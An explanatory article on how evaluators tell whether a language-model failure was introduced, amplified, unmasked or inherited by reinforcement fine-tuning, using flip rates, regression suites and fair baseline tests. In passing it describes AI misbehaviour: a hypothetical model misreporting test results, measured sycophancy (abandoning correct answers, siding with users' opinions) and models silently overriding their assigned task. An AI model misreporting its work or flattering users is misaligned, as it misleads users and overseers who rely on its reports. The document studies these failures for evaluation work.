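# Separating failures introduced by reinforcement fine-tuning from failures inherited from the base model

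## Training stages and four ways a failure can relate to them

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. The early stages give the model most of what it knows about language and the world, and the later ones turn it into an assistant. A failure in the finished model may come from any stage, and the right repair depends on which one. Much of the uncertainty is about whether reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, created the failure or the model already failed in the same way before that stage began.

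### One prompt through the stages

Pretraining, the first stage, produces the base model by adjusting the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the Olmo 3 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In an example from the RLHF Book, an online textbook, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, but because pretraining has not trained it to stop after the answer, it moves on to the governor of Florida and then to fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

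In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach the model this habit by collecting prompts with good responses and training it to imitate the responses. For the 2006 prompt, the example response might be one sentence naming George W. Bush, followed by an end marker. The boundary between pretraining and SFT is not always clean. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into "midtraining", a stage that comes before the base model is finished.

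In reinforcement fine-tuning (RL), the model generates responses, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward comes from human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which one people prefer. The reward model's score is then used as the reward. Raters might favour an answer to the 2006 prompt that also gives the dates of Bush's two terms. Tülu 3 405B, which went through all these stages from the same Llama base, includes those dates in its answer, but we cannot tell from the answer alone which stage added them.

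The other kind of reward comes from an automatic check, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here a program could test whether the response names Bush and return 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses name Bush. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is one reason to think that RL mostly reweights what the base model can already produce.

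Many developers add a step, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. The model generates nothing during this step, so DPO is not RL in the sense used here, although some authors group the two together. Olmo 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so its RL starts from the DPO model, two steps away from the base.

### Why a failure is a rate

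Language models usually pick each token at random, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. An evaluator can therefore estimate a failure rate *p*, the probability that one response to the prompt, under fixed test settings, is a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats *p* as a hidden quantity behind the observed counts. If runs are independent, the probability that *N* responses in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so a prompt with a 10% failure rate passes three runs in a row 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same effect in safety tests, where estimates are near zero with very few samples, then rise and settle only after a moderate number of repeats.

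A failure rate is incomplete without the sampling settings used to measure it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected factual errors that models had made with high confidence, then sampled the same questions again at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random the token choice is. Mistral-7B-Instruct repeated the same wrong answer every time at temperature 0, 68.4% of the time at 0.7, and 44.1% of the time at 1.0.

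The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups simple tasks into families of four similar prompts and runs each prompt six times. For the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on all six runs. A failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

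### The four verdicts

Let *p*₀ be the failure rate before a stage and *p*₁ the rate after it. The counts below are invented to illustrate the definitions.

A failure is *inherited* if its rate was already about as high before the stage, for example 62 failures in 200 responses before and 60 in 200 after. Social bias seems to follow this pattern. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026) scored more than 780 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training) on whether they prefer stereotyped sentences to matched anti-stereotyped ones. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through every later stage, with small shifts for some kinds of bias.

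Later training may have targeted an inherited failure without fixing it. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, used RL to improve a small model, OLMo2-1B, on school mathematics. Responses containing certain phrases, such as "let's recheck", were likely to go wrong. Late in training, these responses succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest, and the model reached these failure-prone points as often as before. RL did not create this weakness, but it was the stage that was supposed to remove it, and a developer will want to record both facts.

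A failure is *amplified* when the earlier model already shows it at a measurable rate and the training stage makes it more frequent. For example, the rate might rise from 10% (20 in 200) to 45% (90 in 200). The evaluator should choose how large a rise counts as amplification before seeing the results.

An *introduced* failure is absent from the earlier model, within a stated limit of detection, and present in the later one. Suppose a failure appears in 0 of 300 responses from the earlier model and 24 of 300 from the later one. Zero in 300 rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. If the earlier model failed once in a thousand responses, the test would probably miss it. Rates far below that still matter in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output, over a million queries a day, means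 about one harmful output daily. The label "introduced" is therefore always provisional, because sampling more responses from the earlier model may show that the failure was already there and training amplified it.

The *unmasked* failure is the easiest of the four to misread. It appears because the later model now gets far enough into a task to commit it. For example, the last step of a coding task might be to report the test results honestly. The earlier model reaches that step in 10 of 200 runs and misreports in 4 of them, while the later model reaches it in 180 of 200 and misreports in 72. The failure rate over all runs rises from 2% to 36%, but among runs that reach the step it is 40% for both models. This suggests that RL made the model more competent without changing its honesty at that step, although the comparison relies on only ten early runs. If no early run had reached the step,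 the earlier model's failure rate there would be unknown, and the counts could not show whether the failure was unmasked or introduced.

Some failures can occur only after a model gets something right. For example, one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. If RL raises accuracy, the model has more correct answers to abandon, so the count can rise even if the model is no more likely to give way.

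### Base model or starting checkpoint

How a failure is classified depends on which two models the evaluator compares. To isolate the effect of RL, the evaluator needs the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which the RL run began. Developers often release only the base and finished models, which makes them the natural pair to compare, but that comparison measures the combined effect of SFT, DPO and RL.

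The difference can be large. Huang and colleagues tested every stage of Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of three open models. The table gives some of their results as percentages, averaged over whole test sets. For both models in the table, the last stage is RLVR, which starts from the DPO checkpoint.

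| Failure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final | Base to final | DPO to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, confident factual errors | 0.28 | 1.16 | 2.79 | 3.83 | +3.55 | +1.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B, abandons a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | −10.5 | +4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, sides with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +21.9 | +11.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, sides with the user's opinion | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +21.4 | +1.5 |

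Confident errors in Tülu 3 grew 13.7-fold when measured from the base model, but 37% when measured from the checkpoint where RL began. Both figures support "amplified", but most of the 13.7-fold growth came from SFT and DPO. In the second row, even the direction of the change depends on the starting point. The finished OLMo 3 abandons correct answers less often than its base model, but the rate rose during RL. SFT had lowered it by 17.9 points, and the two later stages together raised it by 7.4 points.

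The opinion rows show why a rule of thumb is not enough. The two models have almost the same total rise, but RL accounts for more than half of it in OLMo 3 and hardly any of it in Tülu 3.

Yang and colleagues conclude more broadly that pretraining and SFT establish most sycophancy, since the SFT checkpoint reaches at least 85% of the final model's score in all nine of their comparisons. That ratio slightly understates the effect of the later stages. A score of 50% on the opinion test is neutral, and measured from there, the OLMo 3 SFT model shows 68% of the final model's excess agreement. DPO added only 2.2 points, so their argument that it contributes little still holds, but RL appears to contribute more than the 85% figure implies.

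Ratios of cumulative totals mislead in a similar way. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tracks how far models silently override the task they were given. In one of its comparisons, the gap is 8.7 points after SFT and 2.3 times as large after DPO. But DPO started from the SFT model, so the second figure includes the first 8.7 points. DPO itself added 11.5 points, 1.3 times as much as SFT.

Identifying the starting checkpoint takes some care because release names do not always match ancestry. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the SFT version of InternLM2 descends from InternLM2-Base, while the separately released InternLM2-7B had additional pretraining. The Instruct branch of Olmo 3 has an extra checkpoint in its ancestry because, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), its developers trained it on the SFT data for reasoning models before its own SFT data. For the Olmo 3 RL-Zero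 models, the starting checkpoint is the base model, since RL begins directly from it.

### The counterfactual question and the remedy

Behind the choice of baseline lies a counterfactual: what would this model have done without the RL stage? Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, make the question exact. Let γ be some measure of behaviour on an input *x*, θ the finished model's weights, and θ₍₋S₎ the weights that the same training would have produced with the updates of stage *S* skipped. The effect of the stage is

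τ = γ(*x*, θ) − γ(*x*, θ₍₋S₎).

If *S* is RL and RL came last, the model without stage *S* is the checkpoint from which RL started. The evaluator can run both that checkpoint and the final model, measure the failure rate γ for each, and estimate τ directly.

The effect of an earlier stage on the final model is harder to measure. Without SFT, RL would have started from a different model, sampled different responses and produced a different final model, and no saved copy of that model exists. The 17.9 points in the table are the change between two checkpoints, and the effect of SFT on the finished OLMo 3 could be larger or smaller. Zhang and colleagues estimate such effects mathematically and check the estimates against retraining without the stage. On a three-stage face-image task, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.55 for the first stage and 0.84 for the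 last. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage, and it is not yet known whether the method works for large models.

What a developer should repair depends on how the failure relates to the training stages. If RL introduced or amplified the failure, the developer should check the reward first, because it may be reinforcing the bad behaviour or something that tends to come with it. If RL unmasked the failure, the model is now reaching a part of the task that its training barely covered, and the developer should add examples or RL prompts that reach that part. If the failure was inherited, the developer should look at earlier training stages. Yahia and colleagues infer from the stability of bias that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since stable bias under existing recipes does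 not show that a later stage designed to reduce bias would fail. Wang and Chen tested a repair through further pretraining. They took the phrases that marked failing responses, retrieved 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing them, continued pretraining on that text and repeated the same RL recipe. In 10 of 11 settings, this worked better than using an equal amount of text chosen with neutral phrases. The margin on school mathematics was 2.0 points when the extra text came before midtraining.

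An inherited failure can sometimes be fixed without new pretraining data. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it solved in about 4% of 128 attempts. RL with a right-or-wrong reward raised success only to 10%, so the failure rate fell from 96% to 90% and the failure was nearly all inherited. From the same starting checkpoint, a reward that gave partial credit for five intermediate steps raised success to 92%. Fine-tuning the model on the correct answer before RL with the right-or-wrong reward raised it to 86%. This was an idealised case, because they trained and tested the model on the same problem and built a reward by hand for it.

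## Building a test suite that can detect regressions

All four verdicts depend on failure rates before and after a training stage, so the evaluator needs a set of prompts to run on both models. Software engineers have long used regression testing for this kind of comparison. A regression here is something that used to work and no longer does.

### Regression testing in software

Suppose a programmer has a few hundred tests for a tax calculator, each consisting of an input and the correct output, and reruns them all after editing the program. If a test passed on the last working version and fails on the new one, the edit probably broke something. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) calls rerunning every test "retest-all". This takes longer as the suite grows, so the paper surveys ways to run fewer tests, such as skipping those that only run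 code the edit did not touch.

Engineers also add to the suite over time. The guidance for *SWE-191*, NASA's requirement for regression testing, is to keep any test that has found an error and to repeat all safety tests after even a minor change to safety-critical code.

A test can fail after an edit because the edit exposed a defect that was already in the program. The ISTQB, which certifies software testers, defines regression testing as a search for defects "introduced or uncovered" in unchanged areas of the software (glossary entry in imbus' *regression testing*). RL can also expose a failure that was already in the base model.

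### What carries over to language models

An evaluator can test a fine-tuned model much as developers test software, with a stored test suite, an alert when a test fails, and the starting checkpoint as the last working version. But a failed test is harder to interpret for a model than for conventional software such as a tax calculator.

One difficulty is that a model has no specification, a document that fixes the right output for every input. Tax law determines what a tax calculator should return, but no comparable rules determine the right response to a request for advice. Developers may also use RL to change the intended behaviour. Yoo and Harman distinguish corrective regression testing, where the specification stays the same and the old tests remain valid, from progressive regression testing, where the specification changes and some tests become obsolete. Testing a model after RL often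 involves both. If developers train a model to refuse requests for phishing emails, a stored test that expects a well-written phishing email is obsolete, and failing it is not a regression. Before running the tests, the evaluator should check that the expected behaviour on each prompt is the same for both models.

A training run also has no equivalent of an isolated code change. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai et al., 2021) points out that neural networks do not divide into parts with separate functions, so testing them one component at a time is infeasible. RL adjusts weights that the model may use for any prompt, so no test is safe to skip, and a failed test does not identify a line of code to correct.

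Besides the variation from run to run, an update can change many individual answers even with the randomness turned down. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic, at temperature 0. Across ten pairs of versions, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. An alarm on every such change would go off constantly. The paper recommends setting the alarm on a slice, a group of similar test cases, so that it goes off only when the slice's score falls by more than a chosen threshold.

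Slices also show where regressions are concentrated. In one set of GitHub discussions, 42.5% were toxic, but toxic discussions accounted for 90% of the regressions. An evaluator should therefore label each prompt with its group before the first run.

The suite must also store the exact wording of each prompt, preferably with several wordings per prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with an instruction that included two worked examples.

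### Choosing the prompts

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems with RL, rewarding correct final answers. Users then complain that when a question leaves out a necessary number, the model invents one. RL is plausibly responsible, because every training problem had an answer, so the model was never rewarded for saying that a question could not be answered.

The evaluator should write down what counts as a failure before looking at any results. Here it might be "the response gives a numerical answer without saying that information is missing". Under this definition, a response passes if it assumes a figure and labels it as an assumption. If the evaluator decides such cases after seeing which model produced them, the counts may be biased towards the result the evaluator expects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that two experts should independently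 reach the same pass or fail verdict. It also recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that the task is solvable and the grader accepts a correct answer.

Faulty grading can greatly change a model's score. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other problems and gave the model a less restrictive test set-up, it scored 95%. In a before/after comparison, such a fault is most harmful when it affects one model more than the other. If RL had taught a model to round its answers, a strict grader would count many of these formatting changes as regressions.

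The evaluator should then draw prompts without regard to how either model performs on them. For the missing-figure problem, this could mean taking a random sample of mathematics problems and removing one necessary figure from each. Prompts selected because the finished model failed them, such as those in users' complaints, will tend to make the earlier model look better even if the two are equally reliable (an example of regression to the mean). Selecting prompts that the earlier model passed creates a bias in the same direction. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which is sensible for detecting the return of an old failure but a mistake for determining whether fine-tuning introduced it. The evaluator can still include the complaints as a separate group, but should leave them out of the estimated rates.

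The same bias can arise when choosing checkpoints. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) considers measures that compare a model's current success rate on a prompt with its best rate at any earlier checkpoint. The best observed rate is partly luck, so these measures can suggest forgetting even when the true success rate never fell. As a check, the paper randomly splits each checkpoint's 160 responses per prompt into two halves of 80, so that different responses are used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its success rate.

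Some prompts should come from outside the RL training domain, such as questions about recipes, travel plans and legal deadlines with a necessary detail removed. Training in one area can harm performance in another, and an average score can hide this. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results for an SFT model trained on general preference data with PPO, a common RL algorithm. The model's average over six academic benchmarks barely changed, from 60.5 to 60.7, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.9% to 34.6%. Training the same SFT model with DPO reduced its GSM8K score to 5.5%.

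Other comparisons suggest more areas to test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) tested models on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. Base models trained on reasoning generally improved in mathematics and logic and forgot little, but they had moderate losses on general knowledge and large losses on questions about culture. The study pools SFT and RL, so its results don't show whether RL caused these losses. *CapTrack* (2026) examined models trained for legal and medical work and found the largest losses in robustness and default behaviour, which tests of factual knowledge would miss.

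The suite should also include prompts from the training domain, because RL may not preserve every skill it trains. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked training problems that a model had "mastered", meaning it solved them in every sampled attempt. In 269 of 1,275 later reviews (about 21%), the model solved the problem in only some attempts. Part of this is probably chance, since a model with a 95% success rate on a problem has only a 44% chance of solving it in all 16 of 16 attempts.

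Control prompts test abilities that RL should not affect, such as copying a sentence or spelling a word. They are mainly a check on the test itself. If the finished model stops copying sentences correctly, the evaluator should look for a wrong chat format, a shorter token budget or a broken grader before blaming RL. The results on forgetting mean that RL might damage even these abilities, so the evaluator also has to read some failed responses to tell a faulty set-up from real damage.

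The suite also needs the original versions of the problems, with the missing figures restored. A model that answered every question with "information is missing" would never invent a figure, but it would also fail to solve the problems that can be solved. Anthropic encountered a similar difficulty with web search, where testing only questions that require a search can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

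The evaluator should hold back some prompts, perhaps a random third of each group, until the end. While building the suite, the evaluator will read responses, correct the grader and perhaps notice a pattern, such as invented figures appearing mostly in answers to questions about prices. A pattern found this way needs testing on prompts that weren't used to find it. The held-back prompts also help if developers have adjusted the RL recipe to improve results on the rest of the suite, because those results may no longer represent performance on other prompts.

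### Negative and positive flips

Once both models have answered every prompt in the suite, the evaluator can compare their answers prompt by prompt. A *negative flip* is a prompt that the earlier model got right and the later model got wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. The table below shows invented results for 1,000 prompts, with one response per model to each prompt.

| | Later model right | Later model wrong | Total |
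|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Earlier model wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose from 70% to 82%, through 180 positive flips and 60 negative ones. The *negative flip rate* (NFR) has two definitions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by all prompts, which gives 60/1,000 = 6%. Other papers, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), divide it only by the prompts that the old model got right, which gives 60/700 = 8.6%.

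Dividing the number of regressions by the total number of prompts gives the negative flip rate, which measures how often a user with similar prompts would encounter a regression. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, here 18% − 6% = 12 percentage points. Dividing instead by the number of prompts the earlier model answered correctly gives the share of those prompts that the later model gets wrong.

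Starting from the later model's failures also helps with attribution. The later model failed 180 prompts, and the earlier model had failed 120 of those, so two thirds of the failures look inherited and one third look new. This split is approximate when each model gives one response per prompt, because random sampling alone switches some results between pass and fail.

The number of flips also depends on how accurate the models are, so Yan and colleagues define a relative NFR, which divides the rate over all prompts by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the table, the expected rate is 0.70 × 0.18 = 12.6%, so the relative NFR is 6/12.6, or 48%. The later model flips about half as often as a model with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would.

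Multiple-choice questions need a further correction, because the later model can miss a question that the earlier model guessed correctly, without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips arise this way. If the prompts in the table had four options each, random guessing would produce one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the earlier model's 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky right ones. The later model is wrong 18% of the time, so it would miss about 18 of those 100. Subtracting them from the 60 negative flips leaves 42. This assumes that the two models guess independently. A model and its RL successor probably share many guesses, so the correction probably subtracts too much.

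### From image classifiers to language models

Interest in flips grew partly out of research on how people work with AI systems. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied teams in which a person makes decisions with an AI system's help, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. An update that makes the system more accurate can still make the team perform worse if the system now errs where its users have learned to trust it. The researchers proposed penalising new errors during retraining.

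Yan and colleagues introduced the NFR for image classifiers a year later. They compared two copies of ResNet-152 trained from different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies an NFR of about 5.2% if flips were equally common in both directions. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 produced an NFR of 3%.

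Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in text classifiers. In recognising duplicate questions, replacing BERT-base with the larger model BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but the NFR was 2.82%, about eight times the gain. Retraining BERT-base with a different random seed gave an NFR of 2.32%, so a similar number of flips would probably have appeared without the larger model.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to modern language models. They compared older and newer versions of open models after training a small add-on (an adapter) for each on the same task. The table shows their GSM8K figures as percentages. The last column is calculated from the others.

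| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Gain (points) | NFR, all prompts | NFR, prompts the old model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.72 | 29.91 | 3.19 | 11.60 | 43.4 |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 24.45 | 33.09 | 8.64 | 8.49 | 34.7 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.02 | 48.18 | 18.16 | 5.88 | 19.6 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.41 | 30.02 | 26.61 | 2.01 | 58.9 |

Echterhoff and colleagues report more negative flips where the overall gain was smaller. The NFR over all prompts follows this order exactly, but the NFR over only the problems the old model had solved does not. Phi 1 solved only 3.41% of the problems, so its NFR over all prompts could not have exceeded 3.41%, but its successor failed 59% of the problems it had solved. The pattern is therefore partly due to the choice of denominator. It is also less regular on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the update from Phi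 1 to 1.5 brought a larger gain than the one from Phi 1.5 to 2 and also a higher NFR (7.78% against 6.20%).

None of these updates was a single training stage. Phi 2 differed from Phi 1.5 in both data and size, and every update included a newly trained adapter. An RL run continues from its starting checkpoint's weights, whereas Llama 2 did not continue from Llama 1's, so RL might well cause fewer flips than these updates did. Still, the results show that average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy rose by only 0.17 points from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but the answers to 10.27% of the prompts went from right to wrong.

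*ReCatcher* (2025), a study of code-writing models, isolates the cause of a regression more carefully. It compares each original model with variants produced by either fine-tuning or merging (combining the weights of several models), but not both.

Zhu and colleagues came close to isolating RL by comparing an SFT model with its successor after PPO or DPO. Their prompts had no single right answer, so they counted a negative flip whenever a judge preferred the SFT model's response. After PPO on one dataset, the NFR was 37.7% according to a reward model, 25.8% according to Llama 3 70B and 26.5% according to GPT-4 Turbo. After DPO, the rates were 55.9%, 24.1% and 39.9% respectively, so the choice of judge could more than double the NFR. A response can also be worse than an earlier one and still be acceptable. Evaluators should instead estimate failure rates by grading each response separately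 against the written definition of failure.

Researchers have since measured flips across longer sequences of training stages. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) separately examines the questions a model began answering correctly after the previous training stage, to measure how well it retains new capabilities. An evaluator with checkpoints from SFT, DPO and RL could use the same method to check whether RL undid improvements from SFT or DPO.

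## Giving the base model a fair test

A comparison of failure rates is only as reliable as the test of the earlier model. A base model is easy to test badly because it may keep writing after it answers, or respond to a problem by writing another problem.

The resulting error can favour either verdict. Suppose an evaluator gives the base model 200 of the mathematics problems with a missing figure, in a format it cannot follow. The model invents a figure in 45 responses, points out the missing figure in 5, and writes something unrelated in 150. The finished model invents a figure in 180 of 200 responses, or 90%. The base model did so at the same rate in its real attempts, 45 out of 50. But if the evaluator counts all 200 responses, the base model's failure rate is only 22.5%, and RL seems to have made the failure four times as common.

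When the figures are restored, the same format produces the opposite mistake. An unrelated response now counts as a wrong answer, so the base model seems to fail most of the time. If RL damaged a skill, the base model will seem never to have had it, and the evaluator will record an introduced failure as inherited.

### Underreported baselines

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on RL for reasoning. Most of the papers reported a pre-RL score well below the one published by the model's developers or independent testers. In several cases the starting model, properly tested, beat the RL-trained model.

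One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that RL with correct-answer rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.8 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting score of about 49%. But Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, had measured 64.3% for the same starting model. Against that baseline, the gain is about 14 points. (The gain from random rewards, which the paper put at 21.4 points, falls to about 6.)

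This subtraction also has a weakness, because the two scores come from different set-ups. The better set-up might have raised the score after RL as well. The essay therefore shows that the reported gains are poorly supported, but showing that they are absent would take a rerun of both models. Hochlehnert and colleagues did test some other RL models in the same set-up as their base models. SimpleRL-Zoo, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 76.9%, still 12.6 points above its base model. Most of the RL models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on reasoning, showed no significant gain.

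Changing only the prompt format can change a base model's score by more than any of these gains. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two base models on MATH-500 with four prompt formats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
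| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| R1 template (a described conversation with tags for thinking and answering) | 21.2 | 0.0 |

An evaluator who used only the R1 template would conclude that RL had taught the larger model everything it knew about these problems.

### Prompt format and worked examples

A chat template wraps each turn of a conversation in special markers. Developers usually teach the model these markers after pretraining, so a base model may not handle them properly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. The study therefore gave the base model plain text and the finished model the chat format. When asked about its own nature, the finished model used the word "philosophy" in 34% of responses, compared with fewer than 9% for the base model. The paper acknowledges that this difference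 combines the effects of training and format.

No single format is fair to every base model. The Qwen models in the table did best with the question alone, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these models were pretrained on questions joined to answers. Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer when given the R1 template. To choose a format for each model, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response, whatever its quality, tried to answer the question or just continued the text. This is a good rule for evaluators to copy because it selects the format in which the model attempts the task most often, without favouring one that makes the failure under study more or less common.

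The usual way to get a base model to attempt a task is few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples before the question. In the study of confident factual errors, Huang and colleagues showed base models two examples, one asking who wrote *1984* and one asking for the capital of France. The later models received the same instruction in their chat templates, without examples. The examples teach the base model to give a name and stop, but neither shows a question that the model should decline, so they would push it towards answering in a test of whether models decline questions.

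For the missing-figure problems, the choice of examples could decide the result. If every example ends in a number, the base model will tend to give a number, but if one ends with "information is missing", the base model gets a hint that the finished model did not. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a more neutral design for a task about applying rules. Its prompt contains six worked examples, which show each of three rules once satisfied and once not, and none of these rules appears in the test. An evaluator could similarly take examples from unrelated tasks, balance the kinds of answer, and give both models the same examples.

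### Finding the answer in the response

Most automatic tests use a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in a response. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied what happens when RL changes where a model writes its answer. Asked a multiple-choice science question, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RL, the model put the letter B in a LaTeX box instead. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong.

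On 500 questions from the same benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the reported gain from RL was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor. It was 9.8 points when the same responses were scored with an extractor that accepts a stated answer in either form. Lyu calls the 20.8-point difference the format gain. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average reported gain was 22.5 points, of which 82% was format gain.

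That percentage does not apply to every RL model. Lyu chose the prompts and used extractors that read boxed answers on benchmarks where the developers had not used them. In a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, only 2.1% of the gain was format gain, because the two models differed much less in where they wrote their answers.

A more flexible extractor isn't necessarily fair either. On the ARC-Challenge responses, another extractor that also picks up option letters from the text showed a gain of only 1.0 point. The base model had often written its chosen option on a line by itself, which Lyu's extractor missed. In a pilot with a Llama model, Lyu's extractor showed a loss of 19 points after RL, while results from other extractors differed even on the direction of the change, so an evaluator relying on Lyu's extractor could have reported a serious regression.

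The extraction rate, the share of responses in which the program finds any answer, is a warning sign that is easy to compute. If it differs between the models, the evaluator should read a sample of the responses with no extracted answer. Lyu also recommends scoring the stored responses again with a second extractor, which requires no new runs.

### Temperature, tools and the grader

Temperature affects accuracy as well as variability. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that adjusting the temperature changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Adjusting top-p, which restricts the model to its most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points. They advise tuning both settings separately for each model, and the evaluator should do so on prompts outside the test suite.

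Tools can also make the comparison unfair. Suppose RL taught a model to call a calculator with a special command. The base model may not know the command, in which case it will look worse at arithmetic than it is. The evaluator can test both models without the calculator, then show both an example call and test them with it. If a gap appears only in the second test, the models probably differ in how well they use the tool.

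A person or model grading the responses should not know which model wrote them. Lyu checked the extractor results by having language models read 2,720 responses. For each reading, the model saw only the question, its options and one response. By these readings, 77% of the gain was format gain, close to the original 82%.

Hiding the model's identity can change a conclusion. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked for new reasoning steps in an RL model's solutions to physics problems that it got right and its starting checkpoint got wrong. Readers who knew which solution came from RL were asked only what it contained that the other lacked. Other readers compared unlabelled solutions in both directions. They found a new step in 46% of the successful RL solutions and 50% of the failed ones from the starting checkpoint, so a one-way search would have credited RL with differences that were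 about as common in the other direction. Removing names may not be enough if formatting still identifies a model, for example because it always boxes its answers. The evaluator should remove such formatting before grading where this does not alter the answer.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

When two models are tested with identical settings, any difference beyond chance must come from their weights, but the settings may suit one model better than the other. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) deliberately used the same prompts for base and instruction-tuned models. Because this could be unfair to the latter, the study retested 21 instruction-tuned models with the questions in each model's own template.

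Testing each model with its best settings gives a better estimate of what it can do, but the models then differ in both training and test settings. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing an RL model tested without examples to a base model given several is not fully fair. They argue, reasonably, that if RL is supposed to have improved reasoning, it should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

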